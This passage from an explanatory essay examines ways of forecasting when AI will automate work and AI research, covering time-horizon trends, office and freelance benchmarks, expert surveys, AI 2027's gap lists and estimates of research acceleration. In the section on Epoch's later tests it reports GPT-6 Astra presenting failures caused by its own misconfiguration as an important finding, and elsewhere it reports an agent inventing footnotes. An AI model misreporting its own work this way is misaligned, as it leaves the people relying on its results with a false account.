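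An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to tasks that nobody could complete, an objection Naam considers in an addendum. If 15% of a company's tasks were impossible as written, even a very capable agent would need to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, so its 80% horizon would be short. But impossible and badly specified tasks are part of real work. An employee who receives one is supposed to notice and ask for a different task. METR's well-specified tasks don't require this.

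OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set research priorities and decided which ideas and results to pursue. OpenAI had therefore automated some fairly large subtasks, but its staff still chose between them.

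### A project is not a bundle of tasks

Steve Newman, who co-founded the company behind what became Google Docs, thinks even tests of very long tasks can mislead forecasters. In *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks*, a late-2025 essay in Second Thoughts, he argues that large projects don't divide neatly because people learn things from each subtask that affect the rest. A programmer who finishes a piece of code also understands the problem a little better, and may have found a way to test similar code or noticed something odd about the data. Twenty such observations might eventually lead the programmer to rethink the whole approach. If a separate agent does each subtask and then loses its memory, the code gets written but these lessons don't carry over to the rest of the project.

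An agent could complete every subtask perfectly and still produce a poor project if a better list of subtasks became possible halfway through and nobody noticed. This problem is separate from the small chance of failure at each step.

Newman compares two of his own projects. Writely, the first version of Google Docs, took three people about four months, or one person-year. They could keep the entire system in their heads, and they dealt with problems as they came up. Scalyr, a system for analysing huge quantities of log data, took about 100 person-years over a decade. Midway through, its largest customer left and the company struggled to find new ones. After months of discussion, the team decided that its real advantage was processing data quickly and cheaply, which had been a minor detail of the original idea. The team then spent several years rebuilding the product around that advantage,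 work that no list of subtasks from the first year could have included.

Newman quotes an unpublished forecast that makes the opposite argument. If an AI can already divide up a hard problem, notice its mistakes and revise its plan, it can keep using those skills as projects get longer. On this view, going from one-week to two-week projects should be easier than going from one-hour to two-hour projects, and an AI that can manage a month-long project might be ready for one of any size.

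Newman replies that the skills he used on Writely would have been utterly inadequate for Scalyr and would often have got in the way. On a large project, an engineer has to look through a month of faults and find one change that will prevent a category of them. Engineers rarely need to do this on smaller projects, so they don't learn it there. He also doubts that AI systems can pick out the relevant details from a mass of information, or keep learning on the job as an experienced engineer does.

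The evidence since then is mixed. The doubling time for time horizons has fallen from about seven months to 3.6 months, as we would expect if AIs were learning general planning skills. But more training on software problems could produce the same acceleration, and METR's tasks have changed too. Nguyen and Fithian's finding that horizons become harder to extend beyond 30 minutes slightly supports Newman's view, as does Carlini's compiler project, where the agents needed a person to divide up the work on the Linux kernel. All of this evidence comes from work far smaller than Scalyr. Newman needed years of new experience to run that larger project, but an AI may not have to learn in the same order.

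### From 27 hours to 100 person-years

Newman nevertheless used METR's graph to make a forecast, because he considered it the best tool available. He assumed that software engineering would be fully automated only when AI could handle projects of 100 person-years. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is 200,000 hours. The best models of the time had a horizon of about two hours, so they needed roughly 16 doublings:

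log₂(200,000 / 2) ≈ 16.6.

Sixteen doublings at seven months each take a little over nine years, so he estimated that AI would reach 50% success at the beginning of 2035. He added a few years for it to reach full competence.

Starting from 27 hours, the same calculation gives log₂(200,000 / 27) ≈ 12.9 doublings. At 3.6 months each, they take 46 months, which moves the date to about autumn 2030. The table shows how much the date depends on the inputs.

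| Starting horizon | Doubling time | Doublings needed | 50% horizon reaches 100 person-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours, late 2025 | 7 months | about 16 | Early 2035 |
| 2 hours, late 2025 | 4 months | about 16 | Early 2031 |
| 27 hours, November 2026 | 3.6 months | 12.9 | Autumn 2030 |
| 27 hours, November 2026 | 7 months | 12.9 | Spring 2034 |
| 49 minutes, November 2026 | 3.6 months | 17.9 | Spring 2032 |

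The last row shows the forecast if horizons on real work are 33 times shorter than on METR's tasks, as Naam estimated for OpenAI at 80% success. This correction delays the date by only a year and a half if real-work horizons grow at the same pace. A return to the old doubling time would delay it by three and a half years. Naam's claim that real-work horizons are growing more slowly therefore matters more to this forecast than his claim that they are shorter.

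Requiring 80% success instead of 50% adds about eight months to the forecast at the current pace, if the 80% horizon remains about one-fifth as long as the 50% horizon. The choice of 100 person-years as the project size matters more. A reader who works on language models replied to Newman that AI research projects usually last three or four months and rarely more than nine. Three people working for six months put in about 3,000 hours, and the same calculation gives the end of 2028 for a project of that size.

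These dates all assume that the trend continues to task lengths thousands of times greater than anyone has measured, and that a 100-person-year project is a very long version of a 27-hour task. Newman disputes the second assumption, so the calculation can show how far his original date has moved under its own assumptions, but it isn't evidence against his argument.

### Office deliverables and freelance projects

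Two benchmarks from 2025 test complete pieces of paid work outside METR's technical fields, and their first results were very different. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI asked experienced professionals in 44 occupations to write tasks based on their own work. Each task is a request for a specified product, such as a legal brief, a spreadsheet or a set of slides, and often includes reference files. An expert takes about seven hours on average to complete one. Other experts then compare the AI's product with a professional's without knowing which is which.

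*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on 240 projects that freelancers had completed for paying clients, in 23 fields including architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. The AI gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work in place of the freelancer's. The projects took the freelancers a median of 11.5 hours and a mean of about 29.

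In the first results, experts rated GPT-5's work at least as good as the professional's in 38.8% of comparisons on *GDPval*. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, reached 47.6%. On the *Remote Labor Index*, GPT-5 completed 1.7% of projects to an acceptable standard, and the best agent completed 2.5%.

The longer freelance projects contain more subtasks and more choices between them, so a lower score is unsurprising. A rough calculation shows how much length might explain. Suppose every *GDPval* task takes seven hours and GPT-5's chance of failure per hour is constant. Its success rate on an 11.5-hour project would then be

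0.388^(11.5 / 7) ≈ 21%.

Half of the freelance projects were no longer than that, so GPT-5 should have completed at least 21% of that half, or about 11% of the whole set. Length could therefore explain at most 28 of the 37 percentage points between its two scores, and 11% is still about six times what GPT-5 actually scored on the projects. If success falls with length as slowly as Mertens and colleagues found for written tasks, GPT-5 would still complete about 35% of 29-hour projects, and length would explain only about 4 points.

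Much of the gap must come from other differences. Many of the freelance projects require video, 3D models or sound, while *GDPval* consists mostly of documents and other office files. The standards also differ. An expert choosing between two reports may prefer one that still needs editing, but freelance work has to be good enough for a client to accept as finished. Among the failed freelance projects, 45.6% were of poor quality and 35.7% were incomplete, and some were both. A project could be incomplete because the AI model chose the wrong next step or because it couldn't produce a certain kind of file.

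Both benchmarks are also easier than ordinary work because, as in Mertens and colleagues' tests, the AI receives a written request from someone who knows what they want. In ordinary work, a freelancer may learn from the client's reaction to a first draft that the brief was wrong.

Scores on *GDPval* rose quickly. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (February 2026) reported that GPT-5.2 had reached parity with industry experts and that Claude Opus 4.6 had probably done better. The economic effects were still small. The freelance scores above are from autumn 2025, before any of the 2026 models were released, so they don't show how many such projects AI could complete now.

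### Three tasks from one writer's job

The same Epoch article describes a test by Anson Ho, a researcher who writes for Epoch's newsletter. He picked three tasks that he or his colleagues had done at work and spent 30 to 60 minutes on each trying to get AI to do it. He then predicted when AI would succeed on its first try, well enough for him to use the result.

| Task | Result in February 2026 | Chance by end of 2026 | Even chance by |
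|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild an interactive website for an economic model | Working site with wrong results and missing features | 10% | Late 2027 |
| Write an article about supplied survey data, with two rounds of comments | Readable, but with so many errors that he would rather start again | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Move a finished article from Google Docs to Substack and Epoch's website | Main text copied to Substack, footnotes invented | 10% | Mid-2028 |

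The third task went worst, even though it has the fewest decisions. Ho knows every step and takes about two hours to do it. Claude could not copy the whole document, so it copied the text block by block, and on a second attempt it began reading the article from screenshots. ChatGPT's browser agent copied the main text but made up the footnotes. The agents failed mostly in carrying out the steps, in a kind of work where METR had found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter. Failing a whole-task test therefore doesn't show that an agent had trouble choosing the next subtask.

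Ho supplied the topic for the article, so the task didn't test Claude's ability to make that important choice. Claude still omitted some of the survey questions, added unsupported explanations, and introduced new mistakes after about forty comments. Ho expected slower progress on the article task than on the website, even though he found the writing easier. Developers have more to gain from improving AI at coding, and the quality of an article is harder to measure.

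Ho doesn't expect to lose his job when AI can do all three tasks, because the bottleneck will move to something else. Epoch's staff used to prepare for podcasts mainly by writing questions in advance. If AI wrote better questions, the staff would still have to understand the answers and ask good follow-ups during the conversation. He therefore thinks forecasters who reduce a job to one activity will tend to predict the job's automation too early.

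His example also shows how a forecaster can miss a subtask. A list of prepared questions divides an interview into parts, but a good follow-up departs from the list to respond to what the guest has just said. Before AI could write the questions, a forecaster might easily have overlooked the follow-ups, since the same person wrote the questions and asked the follow-ups.

### Epoch's later results

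By October, Epoch had expanded Ho's trial into tests of five kinds of work its employees do, including graphic design and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) scored the results against the standards Epoch applies to its staff. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, meeting 65% of the requirements. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model, while at 65% a manager would have rejected the work or sent it back.

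The models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis. They could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on response length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. It had enough information to change the setting and repeat the runs, as a researcher who noticed the mistake would have done, but it went on to the next stage.

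Like the average time saved on a tax return, the 65% doesn't show how close the task is to automation. Hong and colleagues point out that the remaining items may be the hardest. The average they report will also tend to understate progress if they keep removing tasks that AI has mastered. They had already dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

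In November Epoch tested six models, including the two that lead its index of general capabilities. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard for employees. This fits Ho's predictions from February but is a weak test of them. Epoch's later tests cover a broader range of work than his three tasks, and he had given models at most a 10% chance of succeeding at each task by the end of the year. If the three outcomes were independent, his predictions implied a 77% chance of no successes by then.

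METR's 50% horizon, one of the trends Ho relied on, was 27 hours in November, and he had expected it to reach roughly one day by December. He estimated that the website would take a person several days, so by length alone that task is now close to the range where models succeed about half the time. His forecasts for later dates will be more informative, especially the even chances he gave for the website in late 2027 and for publishing an article in mid-2028.

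## Expert surveys and forecasts of automated AI research

Ho forecast when AI would automate three tasks he had done himself. Surveys of AI researchers collect predicted dates for the automation of all human work, and the answers differ by decades depending on whether the question is about tasks or occupations. Forecasts of when AI will automate AI research are more detailed, and some specify exactly how the forecasters divided the work.

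### Every task or every occupation

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at six leading AI venues. Most questions went to random subsets of the respondents. On one question, 1,714 respondents estimated when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". On another, 774 estimated when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both questions concerned what would be feasible, not what firms would adopt, and both excluded things for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury.

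The researchers averaged the individual forecasts. The table shows when the average forecast reaches a 50% chance, along with results from two earlier surveys that used very similar wording. The 2016 survey's date for occupations comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which put it 122 years away.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
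| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The two events should be almost the same. If an occupation is a large task or a collection of tasks, machines that can do every task can also do every occupation.

How respondents divide work into tasks may explain part of the gap. Someone who reads "every task" may picture a list of separate pieces of work, and think about the decisions that connect them only when the question mentions a whole occupation. If so, that part of the gap reflects how much respondents think such a list leaves out.

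The survey can't confirm this, because the questions also differed in other ways. Grace and colleagues point out that only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents also had to estimate when the jobs of truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher would be automated, and name an occupation they expected to be among the last. The most common answers were in computing and mathematics, roughly the respondents' own field. Thinking about hard cases first may have led them to give later dates. Some respondents may have considered physical work only when thinking about occupations, or may have estimated when automation would be adopted rather than when it would be feasible, despite the instructions.

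The answer format, which had nothing to do with tasks, also changed the dates substantially. Half of the respondents gave the year in which an event would reach a stated probability, and the other half gave the probability for a stated year. For the question about tasks, the 50% date was 17 years away in the first group and 34 years away in the second. Researchers would need to keep the instructions, earlier questions and answer format the same, and change only whether the question was about tasks or occupations, to isolate the effect of decomposition.

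Two of the survey's shorter questions come closer to that comparison. Respondents expected AI to be able to replicate a high-quality machine-learning paper in about 12 years, and to research and write one in about 19. Writing a new paper requires choosing a question and method, which a replication takes from the original paper. The difference suggests that respondents thought these choices would be hard to automate, although a new paper also involves more work of other kinds.

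*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a survey from 2019, tried to make "tasks" more precise. It defines human-level machine intelligence as machines doing over 90% of O*NET's tasks better than the median person paid to do them, so respondents had at least a reference to an actual list. But O*NET doesn't list moving between tasks, and a machine could meet the definition while failing at nearly a tenth of the listed tasks.

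### A benchmark and a list of gaps

In April 2025, a group of forecasters published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. In the supporting analysis, *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when a leading AI company would have a "superhuman coder". This is a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, 30 times as fast, and that needs so little computing power that the company could run 30 copies for every human research engineer on 5% of its total. Coding here includes implementing experiments, but not thinking of them or deciding which to run.

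Lifland and Jurkovic's method, called benchmarks and gaps, has two steps. The first is to forecast when AI will saturate RE-Bench, a benchmark of research-engineering problems such as writing scripts to train models and making code run faster. They used five of its seven problems. The median human scored 0.66 after eight hours, and the best AI system scored about 0.6 when only its best attempt counted. They counted the benchmark as saturated at 1.5, roughly the level of the best human. An S-shaped curve fitted to past record scores reached that level in 2026.

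The second step is to list what a system with that score would still lack and estimate how long each gap would take to close at the 2024 pace of AI progress. Two professional forecasters from FutureSearch also made estimates. The table shows the medians in months.

| Gap | What AI must also be able to do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Complete month-long projects with clear instructions and tests | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
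| Complexity | Work in codebases of over 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Feedback | Work from a vague description, with no tests supplied | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects | Handle several projects that interact | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialisation | Work on an AI company's own projects | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | Do all this 30 times as fast, with 30 times as many agents as engineers | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
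| Other | Anything the list has missed | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of medians | | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The sums are only a rough guide because the estimates are very uncertain. For example, Lifland's 80% range for the feedback gap runs from less than a month to 45 months. The forecasters therefore ran simulations that drew a length for each gap, added them up, and shortened the total to allow for AI speeding up its own development. The medians were 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch, a spread of five years even though all the forecasters used the same list of gaps.

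### How changing the list moves the date

The list of gaps also affects the forecast date. Suppose RE-Bench is saturated at the start of July 2026, closing each gap takes as long as Lifland's median estimate, and AI does not speed up its own progress.

| Change to the list | Total | Superhuman coder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5 months | January 2030 |
| Leave out the feedback gap | 36.5 months | July 2029 |
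| Leave out the allowance for anything missed | 37 months | August 2029 |
| Add six months for choosing experiments | 48.5 months | July 2030 |

Splitting a gap can change the forecast date even if the average total length stays the same. Suppose a forecaster treats feedback and parallel projects as one gap, with a 60% chance of taking 4 months and a 40% chance of taking 24. The median is 4 months and the average is 12. The forecaster then splits it into two gaps, each with a 60% chance of taking 2 months and a 40% chance of taking 12. The average total is still 12 months. But if the two gaps are independent, both are short only 36% of the time, so the median total rises to 14 months. If they are always short or long together, the median stays at 4. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed a positive correlation, which is between these two cases.

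Splitting the work more finely tends to make AI look closer to automating it under Finnveden's procedure, but here it can make automation look further away, because the forecaster adds up the gaps instead of checking each one against a benchmark. Leaving something out makes the forecast more optimistic under both methods.

A gap's length also depends on its place in the list, since each milestone includes all the earlier ones. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated a short gap for parallel projects because they thought the skill of handling them overlapped with handling long projects and complex code. If parallel projects came first, their gap would be longer because it would include more of the time needed to develop the shared skills.

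The feedback gap is the gap most like choosing the next subtask, since an engineer with only a vague description has to decide what to build and when it's finished. The forecasters also disagreed most about this gap in absolute terms, with medians from 3 to 18.3 months. Lifland and Jurkovic based their estimates on how much RE-Bench scores fall when a system can't make several attempts and keep the highest-scoring one. That drop is reasonable evidence of how much an automatic score helps, but it doesn't measure whether the system could work out what a vague request requires.

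### Objections and revisions

The most important objection to the method is that people don't know in advance what belongs on the list. One critic quoted in *Comments on AI 2027* argues that forecasters keep discovering new gaps after AI has passed the original ones. *Comments on AI 2027* replies that with earlier benchmarks, it was usually clearer that solving them would leave AI far from superhuman coding. But it accepts the warning, since people once thought a machine would need general intelligence to play chess.

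The last row of gaps, an allowance for any that the list omits, partly addresses this objection. It makes up 13% of Lifland's total and 20% of FutureSearch's. Including it is better than assuming the list is complete, but the forecasters have little basis for choosing its size.

Lifland revised the model in May 2025 after feedback, and his median moved from 2028 to 2030. In a later exchange, the forecasters agreed with a critic that their dates for saturating RE-Bench were inconsistent with the trend in time horizons, and that the benchmark perhaps shouldn't be part of the method. FutureSearch still defended the method in *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, its account of its own forecast, because forecasters can estimate each category separately and add the results. Its median was January 2032 from the method alone and November 2033 after other considerations.

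Separate estimates make it easier to see where forecasters disagree. If FutureSearch had used Lifland's figure for feedback, its total would have fallen by about a year. But comparing estimates doesn't help find a gap that all the forecasters overlooked.

### Research taste

A company with a superhuman coder still needs to decide what to code. The forecasters call the skill of choosing which experiments to run "research taste". If each experiment is a subtask, research taste is the skill of choosing the next subtask.

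Taste matters because experiments use scarce computing power. Suppose a laboratory has enough computers to run 20 experiments a month. If one in 20 leads to an improvement, the laboratory makes one improvement a month, and writing the code faster won't change that. A researcher whose ideas work one time in five would make four improvements a month with the same computers.

AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* treated the superhuman AI researcher as a separate milestone that could not come before the superhuman coder, because coding is part of research. Lifland and Jurkovic expected the first superhuman coder to have research taste at least as good as the median researcher's at a leading AI company, but their definition of a superhuman coder didn't require it.

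In December 2025, the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, replaced these forecasts with the *AI Futures Model* (2025), a single model covering both coding and later progress. It put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the earlier model had, largely because the forecasters now expected less help from AI before that point. They used METR's time horizons to date full coding automation, so they didn't need a list of gaps.

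The model compares AI's research taste with that of human researchers. In the project's simplest recent forecast, taste improves in a straight line at the recent pace of AI progress. The forecasters can also infer AI's taste from how much it speeds up progress. If they keep only the simulations that match their estimate of the speedup by November 2026, AI's taste in September 2026 typically matches that of a median researcher.

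This conclusion is inferred from the model rather than from a test of how well AI chooses experiments. A laboratory could also speed up because AI writes code faster or finds mistakes sooner. In the more direct tests described earlier, METR's staff found none of the models' designs for new evaluations useful, and Epoch's staff found that models had trouble turning promising ideas into workable experiments. Those tests used public models, and a laboratory's internal models may be better, but the results give some reason to doubt that AI chose experiments as well as a typical researcher.

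### The estimate that moved the dates to 2027

From August to October 2026, a METR team studied whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the team examined data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

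To measure the pace, the team used an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit a single jump with no other change of pace, but the internal models make that explanation much harder to defend.

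Outsiders can't check all of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the team had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping its competitors. METR also acknowledges that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, concluded from METR's figures that AI was speeding up progress to about 1.7 times what it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a speedup by November 2026 below 4%. The estimated speedup was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

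All the forecasters who wrote the update now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They consider AI researchers superhuman if a company would rather rely entirely on them than have the world's best human researchers without AI. The earliest previous forecast, Daniel Kokotajlo's, gave a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. The forecasters also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

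They used several methods, including these five.

| What the forecasters used | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Shares of Anthropic's research tasks at different levels of automation | Late 2027 |
| Growth in AI's help with research for each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
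| The full model, restricted to a 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |

The close agreement between the methods offers limited reassurance, because most of them rely on data from Anthropic or on METR's analysis of that data. The full model also gives a later date when the forecasters require it to match their estimate that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of only 1.2 in May.

The third method again depends on a list of tasks. If AI does 95% of the listed research tasks and people still choose the experiments, the remaining 5% could determine how fast the laboratory improves. The full model does treat taste, the skill of choosing experiments, separately, but AI's level of taste has to be inferred.

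### From faster progress to faster researchers

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as productive, because progress comes partly from more computing power and partly from better methods (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). If each normally contributes half and growth in computing power stays the same, methods have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. If methods normally contribute two-thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast.

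Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and computing for experiments are equally important:

progress in methods ∝ √(labour × computing for experiments).

She estimates that, with a fixed amount of computing, making methods improve two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. She raises this to about ten times because easy improvements run out sooner when progress is faster. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times, surprisingly close to her figure.

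In a July 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa guessed that research progress, not counting growth in computing power, would double when researchers became about 3.5 times as productive. Cotra's formula gives a similar figure of four times.

Both estimates depend on how much extra labour can make up for a shortage of computing. In Jones and Tonetti's formula, with equal weights and σ at one half, ten times the labour raises output by only 82%, and unlimited labour would at most double it. If labour and computing combine in that way, faster coding alone can't have tripled the pace of progress in methods. A tripling would also require AI to help researchers choose better experiments or run them more efficiently. Cotra's formula doesn't separate better choices from more labour, so it can't be used to measure AI's research taste.

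The staff's figure of 12 also has problems. A May survey by METR (2026) distinguished how much AI speeds up people's work from how much it raises the value of their output. The two can differ because people switch to tasks that AI does quickly. For example, an engineer might use AI to make a chart in ten minutes that would have taken three hours by hand, but that they wouldn't have made at all without AI. The chart was made 18 times faster but may add little to the research. Kwa raises a similar concern about counting code. AI may write more than twice as much code as a person for the same function, and some of the extra code may be worth only 5% to 20% as much as normal code.

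Measured gains can also be too low. In February, METR (2026) reported that its study of developers was missing many of the tasks on which the developers expected AI to help most, and probably many of AI's heaviest users, so METR considered its estimate a likely lower bound. Researchers can measure someone's speed without dividing a job into subtasks, but the result still depends on which jobs they measure and whether those jobs would have been worth doing without AI.

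### Forecasts without a task list

Forecasters can also start from what a human brain can do instead of what AI can do now. Ege Erdil of Epoch AI defended this approach in March 2025, arguing that past trends help predict progress on tasks that AI already does moderately well, but are misleading for tasks it can't yet do at all. A 2016 table of what AI could do listed none of the abilities that seemed most important nine years later, such as programming and answering questions.

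The human brain shows that some learning method can produce human abilities with a limited amount of computing. Erdil argues that AI developers already have roughly enough computing power and data for most tasks, and lack only a good enough method. He estimates that finding one should take no more than 10⁴⁵ operations, based on physical limits to how much computation evolution could have performed. He puts the amount developers had already spent at up to 10³⁰. If the required amount is equally likely to lie anywhere between those two powers of ten, and total spending grows 1,000-fold by 2030, the chance of finding the method by then is

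3 / (45 − 30) = 20%.

Erdil halves this to allow for errors in the model, then argues that the true chance is significantly higher than 10% because developers can compensate for a worse method with more computing power. His calculation doesn't require anyone to list the subtasks of a job, but it depends heavily on the upper limit. If the limit were 10³⁶ operations, the same formula would give 50%. It also gives a date for human-level AI in general, not for when AI could do the job of a reporter or an AI researcher. To predict which work AI will take over first, Erdil still has to compare kinds of tasks. He expects AI to learn scientific reasoning sooner than movement and perception, which human brains do very efficiently.

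Extending the trend in time horizons also avoids a list, but the forecaster has to decide how long a horizon is enough. For the other method in their 2025 forecast, Lifland put the required horizon at 10 years and Jurkovic at 1.5 months. The difference is about 6.3 doublings, or 28 months at the pace they assumed. The 27-hour horizon that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026 is far below both. By August 2026, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) doubted that any finite horizon necessarily corresponded to the full automation of coding. They preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers, which requires deciding how large a speed-up would amount to full automation.

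Measurements of overall progress have a related weakness, because they show that research has accelerated but not why. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that growth in the best score on its index nearly doubled in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared and companies began to rely more on reinforcement learning. A new training method can therefore cause a similar acceleration. METR tried to rule out such explanations when it estimated that AI caused most of the recent acceleration, but its main evidence isn't public. Epoch AI's index also combines benchmark scores, so it reflects AI's ability to choose what to do next only as far as those benchmarks test it.

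An essay on Cotra's newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, defines automation by what would happen if people stopped working. AI research would be fully automated if the leading company could fire its technical staff and its progress would slow by less than 25%. The essay also defines two earlier stages. At the first, adequacy, AI could make some progress without people. At the second, parity, which AI would reach shortly before full automation, losing the AI systems would slow progress more than losing the people.

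These definitions include choosing the next subtask whenever the work requires it, because no people would be left to do it. They also depend on arbitrary thresholds, and according to the essay, changing the definition can double or triple a forecast of a few years. But the main difficulty is that no company will run the experiment when AI first becomes adequate, because its staff would still be far more productive than AI working alone. Forecasters must therefore estimate the result from benchmarks, measured speed-ups or the shares of tasks that AI already does.
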